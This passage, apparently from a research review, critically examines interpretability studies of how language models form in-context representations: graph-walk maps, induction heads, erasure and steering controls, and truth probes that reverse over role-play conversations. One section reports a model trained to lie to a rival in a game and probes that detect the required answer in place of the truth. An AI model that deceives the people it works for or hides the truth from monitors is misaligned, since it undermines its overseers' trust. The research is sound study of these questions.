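In a replication, jackransome removed the map instead of moving words around it. All the prompts used the same words in the same places, but the planes that PCA found still varied a little between walks. jackransome therefore combined the planes from ten walks into a three-dimensional subspace that contained 93.3% of their variation, then removed this subspace from the model's vectors. Average accuracy on ten new 1,500-token prompts fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. When a random three-dimensional subspace was removed instead, accuracy was 89.7%.

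The 20-point drop is substantial, but the control is weak. A random three-dimensional subspace contains on average 3/4,096 of the squared distance between two words, or less than 0.1%. The averages of sixteen words can differ along at most 15 directions. Three of those chosen at random would contain 20% of the differences, and the main principal components contain more. Erasing the map therefore removes much more of what distinguishes the words than the control does. A fairer control would remove three other directions along which the sixteen words differ.

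Matsutani and colleagues used a stronger control in a related task, where the model had to do more than continue the walk. They compared erasing the map with a random change that disturbed each vector by the same amount. Erasing the map did more damage, particularly when the prompt included worked examples from other maps. But they describe the model's use of the map as "still partial" and point out that their control doesn't rule out effects from other information relevant to the task.

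jackransome then combined the erasure with head ablations. The post calls the disabled heads "copy heads", and its figures match those for Arditi's previous-token heads. Disabling the top 32 reduced accuracy to 28%, and also erasing the subspace reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. With only the top two heads disabled, the two losses seemed to add up as well. jackransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the predictions, and that the heads also contribute in other ways.

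Disabling the 32 heads should already have destroyed most of the grid, as it did in Arditi's experiment, but erasing the subspace still caused a further loss of 8 points. The subspace therefore probably contains something else that the model uses, such as information about which word is which. Weaker previous-token heads could also have left a faint map there. Either way, the map can't account for all of the loss from erasing the subspace.

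### Belief and evidence

Another approach is to fit a formula to the model's accuracy and ask what its parameters reveal. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe learning from a prompt as a change in belief. In their main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered yes-or-no questions after reading up to 128 answers that fitted a particular persona, such as a psychopath. They modelled the odds that the model would answer in line with the persona as

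log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is how plausible the persona is to the model before it sees any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence. α, which is between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The last term represents *activation steering*, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state; m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect.

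For illustration, suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the odds become even when √N = 6, after 36 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, they become even when √N = 4, after 16 examples. Converting log odds to probabilities gives an S-shaped curve, so a model can seem to change its behaviour suddenly even though the evidence has grown gradually. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

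The formula describes behaviour very well, but many mechanisms could produce the same curve, including a copying circuit that needs to see a pattern several times. Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that both Bayesian updating and induction circuits contribute to in-context learning. But the word "dual" in the study's title refers to prompting and steering, and its main experiments don't involve graphs or test for induction circuits.

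#### A preference for simpler maps

Kowalyshyn and colleagues adapted the formula to graph tracing. They proposed that the model starts out with lower odds for more complex maps:

b = b_0 − λC,

where C is the number of bits needed to list the map's edges. They counted 4 bits per edge, since 4 bits are enough to pick out one of sixteen words. The 4×4 grid has 24 edges and so a complexity of 96 bits, and the sixteen-word ring has 16 edges and a complexity of 64. A positive λ would mean that the model needs more evidence to accept a more complex map. They did find a positive λ, and they argue that induction heads would give a value near zero because these heads record transitions in the same way on any map.

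However, a copying circuit could also learn the grid more slowly than the ring, because the grid has more word pairs. A walk of 1,400 words crosses each edge of the ring about 87 times on average, but each edge of the grid only about 58 times. An induction head also divides its attention among up to four possible next words on the grid, compared with two on the ring, so each word gets a smaller boost.

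With only two maps, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Since both maps have sixteen words, their complexity is proportional to their number of edges. λ and b_0 only describe two starting values, one for each map, so anything that lowers the grid's starting value will make λ positive. A better experiment would compare the grid with an irregular map that has the same number of edges and the same number of neighbours for each word. Both maps would have a complexity of 96 bits on this measure, and copying should work about equally well on them, but a model that inferred the overall layout might do better on the regular grid.

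The size of λ is also uncertain in the condition where both maps used the same words. The fitted value of b_0 stopped at −15, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed their estimate of λ towards zero.

When prompts mixed walks on the two maps, the model needed a longer prompt to learn the grid as the proportion of ring segments increased. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps compete and say that a simple copying account can't explain it. But a prompt that is half ring has only half as many steps on the grid, which would slow copying too. Their own formula allows for this by counting only each map's share of the prompt. When the maps use the same words, an induction head will also retrieve some ring neighbours, which lowers the score for the grid.

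### Two maps in one prompt

In the mixed prompts, the grid and the ring appeared in separate principal components instead of as a single blend, which at first seems to be stronger evidence of a map.

A short calculation suggests that neighbour mixing could produce both shapes. It adds to each word's own vector equal shares of the average of its grid neighbours and the average of its ring neighbours, with the words placed on the grid and the ring independently. On average, the two smooth patterns that form the ring are scaled by a factor of about 1.43 and the two that form the grid by about 1.36, compared with 0.93 for all non-constant patterns. Both shapes would therefore stand out, and PCA would tend to put them in different components.

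The two shapes might not separate perfectly, because the ring's next two patterns grow by about 1.32, nearly as much as the grid's. How cleanly they separate would depend on the layouts. Still, both shapes could appear in one set of vectors even if the model hadn't inferred two maps.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues say that the geometry and the behaviour "move together" as the prompt grows. The ring became clearer in their plots, but its normalised energy didn't fall, so this measure doesn't support the claim.

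#### Changing the model's preference

To test whether the geometry affects predictions, Kowalyshyn and colleagues made pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, one from a walk on the grid and one from a walk on the ring. They measured the model's preference by comparing the average score it gave the word's grid neighbours with the average for its ring neighbours. On their scale, 0 is the preference in the ring prompt and 1 is the preference in the grid prompt.

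They first used activation patching, copying the vector at the last word of the grid prompt into the same position in the ring prompt. This moved the preference to 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The model computes its prediction from the vector at the last word, so by layer 30 of a 32-layer network this vector already contains most of the answer. Copying it transfers the prediction almost completely, however the model computed it.

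Steering is more informative because it doesn't copy a whole answer from one prompt to another. The researchers calculated the average difference between grid and ring vectors at the last word, using 1,000 prompts for each map. They added five times this difference to new ring prompts, which moved the preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 0.019, and a vector calculated after shuffling the grid and ring labels had almost no effect. Subtracting the difference moved the preference in the opposite direction.

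Llama's internal state contains a direction that distinguishes grid prompts from ring prompts and affects its predictions. But at its natural strength, the average difference moved the preference by only 0.087. This effect may also not depend on a map of the grid. Words in the middle of the grid have more neighbours than words at the corners, so grid prompts lead the model to predict them more often. If the words kept the same places in every prompt, the average difference would include a general boost for those central words. Adding it would then favour grid neighbours on average, even if the model had no information about where the current word was on the grid.

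#### Edges the prompt never showed

The clearest way to tell whether a model is using a map or copying is to test it on an edge that the walk has never crossed. If the walk has visited "bird" and "milk" often, but never one directly after the other, a copying circuit has no earlier "bird milk" to retrieve, whereas a model with a map could still predict the step because the two words are neighbours on the map.

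The result that looks like the strongest evidence against pure copying appears to be of this kind. In the patching experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues separately analysed grid edges that they describe as held out. After patching, the average score difference for these edges rose from −2.8 at layer 16 to 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. They conclude that the patched vectors favour grid neighbours even for edges that never appeared in the ring prompt.

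But the vector came from a grid prompt of 1,400 words, where the walk would have crossed each edge dozens of times. An induction circuit could have copied the right neighbours and written them into the vector, and patching would then have carried them into the ring prompt. We would therefore expect this result whether the model was copying neighbours or using a map.

The steering experiment added the same average vector to every prompt, so it had no such source for individual edges. The scores for held-out edges were much harder to change in that experiment.

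A proper test would leave some edges out of the grid prompt too, and check whether the model still favours them. The hidden-grid experiment did this, but the ordinary meanings of its words could have helped the model. Repeating it with unrelated words and the induction heads disabled would show more directly whether Llama can predict a step from the map alone.

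## Whether models can use the new representations in other tasks

A model can continue a walk by copying earlier moves, so success at that task is weak evidence that it can use the map. Someone who had worked out the map could also say which word is two steps below "apple", even though the walk never goes from one to the other in a single move. Lepori and colleagues found that most models did badly on tasks like this, even when their vectors matched the map well.

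### Inert and deployable representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise it is *inert* there, even if a researcher can read it out of the vectors. A *flexibly deployable* representation is deployable in contexts other than the one that produced it. A map of the sixteen words could be deployable while the model continues the walk but inert when the model then answers a question about the map.

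These definitions are causal, but the main experiments don't change anything inside the network. Lepori and colleagues measure how well the vectors match the map and how well the model does the task. When the match is good but the answers are poor, they infer that the representation is inert. However, a model could also answer poorly because it uses the map badly. Low accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the representation is inert than finding that the answers stay the same when the map is removed.

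### Distance correlation

To measure the match, they use normalised Dirichlet energy and the *distance correlation* mentioned earlier:

DC = correlation between ‖h_i − h_j‖ and the number of steps from i to j, over all pairs (i, j).

Here h_i is again the class-mean representation of word i. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher values mean a better match.

For example, the ring apple–fig–pear–onion is also a 2×2 grid. If the words' vectors lie in the right order at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, neighbours are 1 apart and opposite words are about 1.41 apart, so the correlation between distance and number of steps is 1. If the vectors for "fig" and "pear" swap places, the correlation falls to −0.5. Shrinking the square changes neither correlation.

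On larger grids, even a perfect representation of the map scores slightly less than 1, because we measure distances between vectors in straight lines but count distances on the map in steps along the grid. A flat, evenly spaced 4×4 grid scores about 0.96.

A model can have a high distance correlation without having worked out long distances. In the toy model of neighbour mixing, a single short-range step on the 4×4 grid already produces a correlation of about 0.82. A high correlation can therefore show that the vectors contain a map, but not whether the model inferred it or mixing produced it.

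### Delaying the prediction

In the first experiment, Lepori and colleagues kept the original task and changed only where the walk appeared. They used the same models as in their geometry measurements, three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B. In one condition, the walk was in the model's own partly written reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, along with a request for the next word, and a few formatting tokens separated the end of the walk from the start of the model's answer.

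The geometry was about equally good in both conditions, but the predictions were reliable only in the first. This held over 1,000 assignments of words to positions. Lepori and colleagues had chosen the context length that gave the highest distance correlation for each model and map, which ranged from 100 to 1,600. Park and colleagues had found that accurate predictions sometimes require a longer prompt than good geometry does, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the test with a context length of 1,500 throughout. This was longer than before for all but three combinations of model and map, but it didn't help.

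They conclude that the representations are largely inert. An induction circuit would explain why the model scores better when it continues the walk in its own reply than when the walk is in the user's message. In its own reply, the model predicts from the last word of the walk, and an induction head can copy whatever followed that word earlier. When the walk is in the user's message, the model predicts from a formatting token that never occurred in the walk, so it must first find the last word and then look up what followed it. If this explanation is right, the good scores came from copying, and the model may not have used the map in either condition.

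### Adaptive world modelling

The second experiment asks for something that copying can't supply. In *adaptive world modelling*, the model reads a walk and then a few examples that map one word to another by a fixed rule on the map. It has to infer the rule and apply it to a new word. With the 4×4 grid from the earlier experiments,

```
apple   house   box     rock
bird    milk    sand    math
car     plane   sun     code
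egg     opera   mango   phone
```

and the rule "two steps down", the examples after the walk might be

```
apple → car      house → plane    box → sun
rock → code      bird → egg       milk → opera
```

and the question "sand → ?". The answer is "mango". The walk never contains "sand" directly followed by "mango", so there is no such pair to copy. A model with the map could notice that every answer lies two rows below its question and do the same for "sand".

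Lepori and colleagues also used a one-step rule and, on the 5×5 grid, a rule that goes two steps in one direction and one in the other. Most prompts contained ten examples. The two-step rule on the 4×4 grid has only eight valid pairs, so those prompts contained six examples.

All four open-weights models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the 4×4 grid. Even these are less impressive than they look, because a model can do fairly well by guessing:

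- Under a one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the word in the question. Picking a random neighbour from the walk gives about 53% on the 16-word line, 52% on the 25-word line, 33% on the 4×4 grid and 31% on the 5×5 grid.
- A model can also avoid words that have already served as answers, since no answer occurs twice. On the 4×4 grid, choosing at random among the neighbours that remain would give about 59%, well above what the models achieved.
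- For the two-step rule on the 4×4 grid, the six examples and the question use up 13 of the 16 words. In the case above, only "math", "mango" and "phone" are left, so guessing among unused words gives 33%.

Lepori and colleagues calculated only the random-neighbour baseline. The other two baselines further weaken the case for a usable map, since a score of 40% on the two-step rule is only slightly better than elimination would give.

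#### Why the models fail

One possible reason is that the models can't work out the rule from so few examples. To test this, Lepori and colleagues wrote each word's coordinates into the prompt, in lines such as "Coordinates: 0 0 Item: city". Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid with both the one-step and two-step rules. The models can therefore learn the rule, but they have difficulty when they must get the positions from the walk.

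The models might also fail to connect the examples with the walk. Lepori and colleagues added three earlier rounds of the task to the prompt, each with a 500-word walk and three solved examples on the same 5×5 grid, but accuracy stayed low. Giving Gemma-3-27B a longer walk didn't improve its answers either.

They then compared the geometry in the two parts of the prompt. For words that occurred in both, they divided the normalised energy in the examples by the normalised energy at the end of the walk. The ratio was above 1, which means that the vectors match the map less well in the examples than at the end of the walk. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't carry its new representations over to the examples.

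Neighbour mixing predicts the same result for a more mundane reason. In "apple → car", the token just before "car" is formatting, and the nearest word, "apple", is two steps from "car" on the map, so previous-token heads have no neighbour to mix in. A model could still use the map despite the weaker geometry, by leaving it in the vectors of the walk and attending back to them when it needs a position.

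### Models that reason in writing

Lepori and colleagues also tested four frontier models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them another place to keep the map. A model could list each word's neighbours, draw the grid in text and read off the answer.

Most of the four models were reasonably good at predicting the next word of the walk. In adaptive world modelling, several did much better than the open-weights models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids, even with walks of 1,500 words. Lepori and colleagues present these scores only as plots. When they supplied the coordinates, both Gemini models got the maximum score, so the rule was not what made the task hard.

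When asked about the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size. This test was lenient, because an answer counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. In a separate test, the researchers told the frontier models the grid's size and explained that the examples mapped one position to another. Accuracy rose, but the models still made mistakes.

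If written reasoning compensates for a map the model has formed but doesn't use, limiting the reasoning should lower accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy did often fall when the researchers limited its reasoning to 128 tokens. But written reasoning didn't reliably help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes did much better without it, especially when predicting the next word on line-shaped maps. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash's reasoning was faulty and that the model did better when it had to rely on its internal vectors.

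#### What happens to the vectors during reasoning

Written reasoning may also change the vectors. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. It uses Mystery Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replace the usual terms, so "attack" may mean "pick up". The prompt explains the rules in plain language, so the task resembles renaming a laptop "strawberry" more closely than a random walk does.

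QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the same puzzles with one set of substitute names. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across sets of names. The model did worst when the substitutes formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting, evidently because their pretrained meanings interfered.

Over about the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the vectors for words with the same role became more alike across different sets of names. Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged vectors from late in successful attempts and added them to the vectors for the corresponding words early in new attempts. From layer 20 onwards, this raised accuracy more than adding random vectors did. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names worked best, which suggests that they helped partly by representing a word's role in the puzzle regardless of its name.

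The effects were modest, with gains of up to about 10 percentage points for some names and less on average. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than a shuffled control did. In early layers, even random vectors helped, probably because they disrupted the misleading old meanings. Still, the experiment changes the vectors directly and measures the effect on a difficult task, so it is better evidence that the model can use the representations than good geometry would be.

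QwQ's base model showed similar changes when it read QwQ's reasoning, so the ability to adapt the internal vectors doesn't come from reasoning training. Reasoning models produce the long text in which the adaptation can take place. The written text and the vectors may therefore depend on each other, which makes it hard to treat them as rival explanations.

### Worked examples from other maps

Lepori and colleagues tested models that are no longer the newest, and the way they posed the task also matters. Matsutani and colleagues kept the two-step rule but put complete demonstrations before the task. Each demonstration had its own walk, solved examples and assignment of fruit names to positions. Because the fruits' positions changed, the model couldn't copy an answer from a demonstration and could only learn what kind of task it faced.

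Nine models from seven families became more accurate as the number of demonstrations rose, even when the demonstrations came from maps of a different shape. The map was equally easy to decode from the vectors with or without demonstrations, and the normalised energy in the walk barely changed. But the energy fell in the solved examples, so the words there came to match the map more closely. The demonstrations seem to have helped the models use the map without improving the map itself.

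Part of the gain came from ruling out words that the examples had already used. The Qwen3 models had mostly learned to do this, because they did nearly as well when Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk before the question, which destroys the information about neighbours. The researchers therefore looked separately at the cases in which a model chose one of the three remaining words on the 4×4 grids, where blind guessing would be right a third of the time. Models given examples beat that figure, slightly for Llama-3.2-3B and substantially for larger models.

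Three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, benefited much more. Matsutani and colleagues limited the models' replies to 16 tokens and switched off written reasoning, or set it to low for Gemini. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered all three models' scores, so they must have been using information about the map that elimination doesn't provide.

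This weakens the general claim that language models can't use what they pick up from such a walk. It doesn't explain how the newer models do it, because outsiders can't examine their vectors. The newer models' results also depend on demonstrations, so they don't show how well these models would do on the original version with unlimited reasoning.

In the open Qwen3 models, the demonstrations moved the map into different directions of the vector space. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations couldn't decode the map from prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that later layers can read the map more easily there. Their erasure experiment supports this, since erasure did more damage when the prompt included demonstrations. But demonstrations also change how a model interprets the question, so the relocation could accompany the improvement without causing it.

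### Looking elsewhere in the network

All of these geometric measurements use the vectors of the words in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that a model might encode the map differently. In the algebra experiments described earlier, for instance, models answered correctly by going back to facts in the prompt, without a vector that summed up each symbol.

A model may also form the representation it needs only when it answers. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found this pattern in how Gemma 3 models represent tasks. Their prompts contained example questions and answers, such as words and their antonyms. When they copied the vector at the colon just before an answer into a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task from the original prompt. Vectors from most other formatting tokens had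 much less effect, although a simple decoder could identify the task from vectors throughout the prompt.

So the information that researchers could find most easily had little effect, and the usable form appeared at only a few tokens. If maps behave like tasks, averaging a word's vectors over the walk could miss the representation the model uses. Consistent with this, Matsutani and colleagues found that with more demonstrations, attention from the final token shifted away from the solved examples and towards the walk, as it would if the model were looking up map positions when they were needed.

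A single vector may not hold everything a task needs. On two counting tasks, which may require a model to keep track of a changing state, the copied vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave. A hidden map also wouldn't explain the open-weights models' results on adaptive world modelling, because they should have done better if they had a usable map somewhere else.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that models use some structures they build while reading. In their main task, the model sees descriptions paired with words and then must name what a new description fits, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1-70B was right 75% of the time with one example and 88% with 24. At the last token of the prompt, the researchers found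 a set of directions whose internal arrangement stayed much the same from the middle layers onwards and across different sets of examples. From their interventions, they concluded that these directions are central to the model's answers.

"Moon" already has a meaning, though, and the prompt only tells the model which kind of answer to give. The vector at the last token also has to contain the answer by the later layers, so changing its main directions would affect the output no matter how the model had found the word. The result makes it less plausible that structured representations are generally inert, but it doesn't show that a structure invented in the prompt is as usable as one learned in training. Yona and colleagues, whom Lepori and colleagues cite, did report in 2025 that examples in a prompt can functionally override a familiar word's meaning.

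## Directions that change their meaning during a context

Few people ask a language model to continue a random walk, so researchers have also studied whether ordinary conversation changes a model's representations. They look for a single direction in the vector space that separates, for example, true answers from false ones, then track where answers fall along it as a conversation goes on.

### Linear probes and steering

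To read a single property, a linear probe turns a vector h into one score:

φ(h) = w · h + b.

Researchers fit the direction w and the offset b to labelled examples. For a factuality probe, the examples are the model's vectors for true and false answers, and researchers adjust w and b until true answers tend to score above zero and false ones below. The usual method is *logistic regression*, which estimates the probability that an answer with score φ is true as 1/(1 + e^(−φ)).

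A probe only reads the vector, so it can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the representation. Steering along the probe's direction shows whether changing the representation affects the model's output.

The probe may also be detecting something other than truth. If every true answer in the labeled examples was also the answer a helpful assistant would give, the probe may be detecting helpfulness, and testing its accuracy on similar examples won't show which one it detects.

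### Factual answers over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted such probes mainly to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" was the true answer as often as "no". They gave the model each question with both answers in turn and took the vector at the word "Yes" or "No". To summarise the results, they added up a margin over all questions:

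margin = φ(true answer) − φ(false answer) = w · (h_true − h_false).

A conversation that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the margin, because the offset cancels. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answer higher than the true one.

In one short prompt, the user announced that it was opposite day, and the model's scripted replies included a claim that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After just two such replies, the factuality probe ranked false answers to new questions above true ones. The ranking from a probe for ethical answers also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probes were detecting which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true or ethical one. They therefore refitted the factuality probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to rank true answers first in both cases.

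They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's side. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. On general questions, the refitted probe still ranked the true answers first. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the ranking reversed in both conversations. The chakra questions matter more because their correct answers are less open to debate.

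The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The reversal appeared in nearly all layers where the probe could detect factuality, starting about a third of the way up the model. Gemma 3 12B showed a weaker reversal and the 4B model showed almost none, possibly because it processes long contexts less well. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, also showed the reversal on opposite day. It couldn't be used to test the effect of the conversations, because its answers to the consciousness questions were near chance even without a conversation.

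#### Steering before and after the conversation

A vector taken at "Yes" or "No" comes too late to influence that answer, so for steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer to predict whether it should be "Yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions, but after the chakras conversation it made the model more likely to answer "no". On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. A direction that works in one long context therefore may not work in another.

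The experiment shows that the effect of a fixed intervention can depend on the preceding context. It doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction that flipped, because the intervention used a different direction at a different token.

### A change in the direction or in what the model treats as true

The margins may be negative because the direction stopped indicating truth for these questions. It might now indicate which answer suits the character in the conversation, while the model still separates true from false along some other direction. Alternatively, the direction may still indicate which answers the model treats as true, and the conversation may have changed which ones those are.

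The margin can't distinguish the two. For each question, it depends on the angle θ between the probe's direction and the difference between the two answers' vectors:

w · (h_true − h_false) = ‖w‖ ‖h_true − h_false‖ cos θ.

If the difference keeps its length but turns 60 degrees away from the probe's direction, the margin falls to half its maximum. At 90 degrees the margin is zero, and beyond that it is negative. The two answers may still be as far apart as before, and a new probe might separate them perfectly.

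The readings for general questions stayed stable, so the conversation didn't simply invert the direction. But the character in the chakras conversation presumably also knows that sound can't cross a vacuum, so for those questions the answer in character is also the true one. The opposite-day training rules out a probe that merely tracks explicit instructions to answer falsely, but the probe could still be tracking a role that the conversation has built up gradually.

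Other controls suggest that the role matters more than the content. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious. When the chakras conversation ended with the model criticising its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed negative. The flip also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages, so another model's wording didn't cause it.

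Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation over a lasting change of belief. I think their controls support that, but role-play could happen in two ways. The model could temporarily treat the character's claims as true, or it could keep track of the truth and separately represent what the character would say.

#### A truth probe that measured something else

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's output can flip while the truth remains readable. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. For allies, the true bit and the required answer always match, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be measuring either.

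Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it gave the false answer in every test with a rival. Probe scores are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of a 1 above one of a 0, so chance is 0.5. A probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. The required answer to a rival is always the opposite of the bit, so the same probe would score 0.994 at detecting the required answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit.

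That probe may have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt, and it had about twice as many training examples. Training on both kinds of trial also didn't make the probe reliable on every task. When Jayabahu applied such probes to a task where the model had to infer the bit, the score fell as low as 0.282, although newly fitted probes reached 1.000. Probes from the opposite-day training could also be unreliable on other tasks, since that training separated truth from the expected answer in only one kind of prompt.

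*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe fitted on one kind of lying, where the expected answer was inverted, scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked well on each. A probe trained on many role-play conversations might likewise find the true answers after the chakras conversation. That would mean the model still represented the truth, even though its answers and the original probe indicated the opposite.

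Even a perfect readout would not show whether a direction affects the model's behavior. Jayabahu steered an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B along both directions at the same layer. The direction that gave the more accurate readout of the true bit had a smaller effect on how often the model told a rival the truth.

#### Characters with outdated beliefs

A model's output sometimes changes while its truth probe scores barely move. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. With a detailed system prompt, Llama adopted the character's identity in every test. Its probe scores for false claims the character would have believed were somewhat higher than its scores for other false claims, but still close to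 them. Examples in the prompt gave a similar result.

This is evidence against the idea that a model always treats a character's claims as true while it plays the role. It may not apply to the chakras conversation, which used a different model and probe, and a character that emerged over several exchanges. Explicit pretence may also weaken the effect, as it seemed to in the science-fiction stories, but that can't be the whole explanation because the example-based prompts gave biographical facts without naming the character.

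Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether models would defend a claim when challenged and reason from it when answering a later question. After fine-tuning on a character's answers, Llama defended the character's outdated claims only 14% of the time. Running these tests after the chakras conversation would help show whether the model treated the claims as true, since it should then also use them on questions the conversation hadn't covered.

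### How far context turns a truth direction

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the vector just before a false response from the vector just before a true one. They did this with and without relevant context in the prompt, then measured the angle between the two differences. The differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in direction in the middle layers, but they never fully aligned.

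Context that contradicted what the models had learned in training turned the direction further than context that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory context turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of irrelevant text did. A prompt that gives a familiar word a new meaning also contradicts something the model has learned, so this result is relevant to such prompts.

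The angle may not measure truth alone, because Adarsh and colleagues obtained the two responses by instructing the model to support a statement in one prompt and refute it in the other. The difference for a single statement therefore also includes the difference between supporting and refuting, which context could change too.

Truth probes also depend on the subject of the questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes most of its probes for different tasks as nearly orthogonal, and they transferred poorly. It applies the term loosely, to any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees). But even at 60 degrees, a probe captures only half the separation that a perfectly aligned one would.

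A direction can also be informative on average but unreliable in a single conversation. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for agreement in conversations where two copies of a model started with opposite opinions. Averaged over many conversations, the reading followed the proportion of pairs that agreed. Within a conversation, it switched between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and topic. Independent random numbers would do so about 67% of the time, so much of the movement in a single conversation could be noise.

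### Straighter paths through the vector space

Some geometric measures don't require a labelled direction, but their meaning can depend on the context too. One example is how sharply the path through successive vectors turns, which *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* measured on the grid and in other contexts. If x_k is the vector at token k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k, and the path turns by

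c_k = arccos( v_k · v_(k+1) / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_(k+1)‖) ).

A layer's *straightening* is the average turn at the first layer minus the average turn at that layer. If the path turns by 110 degrees on average at the first layer and by 95 degrees at layer 20, the straightening at layer 20 is 15 degrees. The idea is that a straight path makes the next vector easier to predict, because the model can continue in the same direction.

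On 600 story passages, Gemma-2-27B's path became much straighter in the middle layers, and shuffling the tokens greatly reduced the effect. On the 6×6 grid, the path straightened and the model's scores for valid next words rose as the context grew. Across five context lengths, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with those scores and 0.87 with the gap between valid and invalid words, but any two quantities that grow with context could correlate strongly over so few points. Extrapolation also can't identify the next word of a random walk, though it might help the model narrow the choice to the current word's neighbours.

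Showing the exact test walk once earlier in the prompt barely changed the scores or the straightening. The researchers take this as a sign that the model wasn't only copying. But a walk of 1,024 words crosses each of the grid's 60 edges about 17 times on average, so a circuit that copies word pairs would already have plenty of examples, and an earlier copy of the test walk shouldn't help it much.

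Straightening did not correspond to performance in prompts made of separate questions and answers. In a task that paired countries with their capitals, the path through the formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with more examples, but the path through the answer didn't change significantly, even though the analysis included only prompts that the model completed correctly. In a set of riddles, the answer's path was less straight after eight worked examples than with none. The researchers conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. They didn't alter the straightness of a path to test whether predictions changed, so straightening may accompany good predictions on the grid without contributing to them.

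### Reading the meaning of a newly defined word

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "is a tool" on familiar words such as "hammer" and "apple", then applies it to the second "dax" after a prompt has defined a dax as a small blue tool. A low score could mean that the vector contains only a pointer to the definition, or that it contains the information in a direction the probe doesn't measure, much as the new order of the weekdays appeared in different components from the calendar order. A new probe, fitted on other made-up words that the prompt defines as tools or fruit, would help distinguish these possibilities.

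A high score needs checking too, because the probe may respond to any mention of a tool in the prompt. The researcher could test it on one prompt that defines a dax as a tool and a wug as a fruit, and another that swaps the definitions. Both prompts mention a tool and a fruit, so the probe would have to detect which word has which meaning to get both right.

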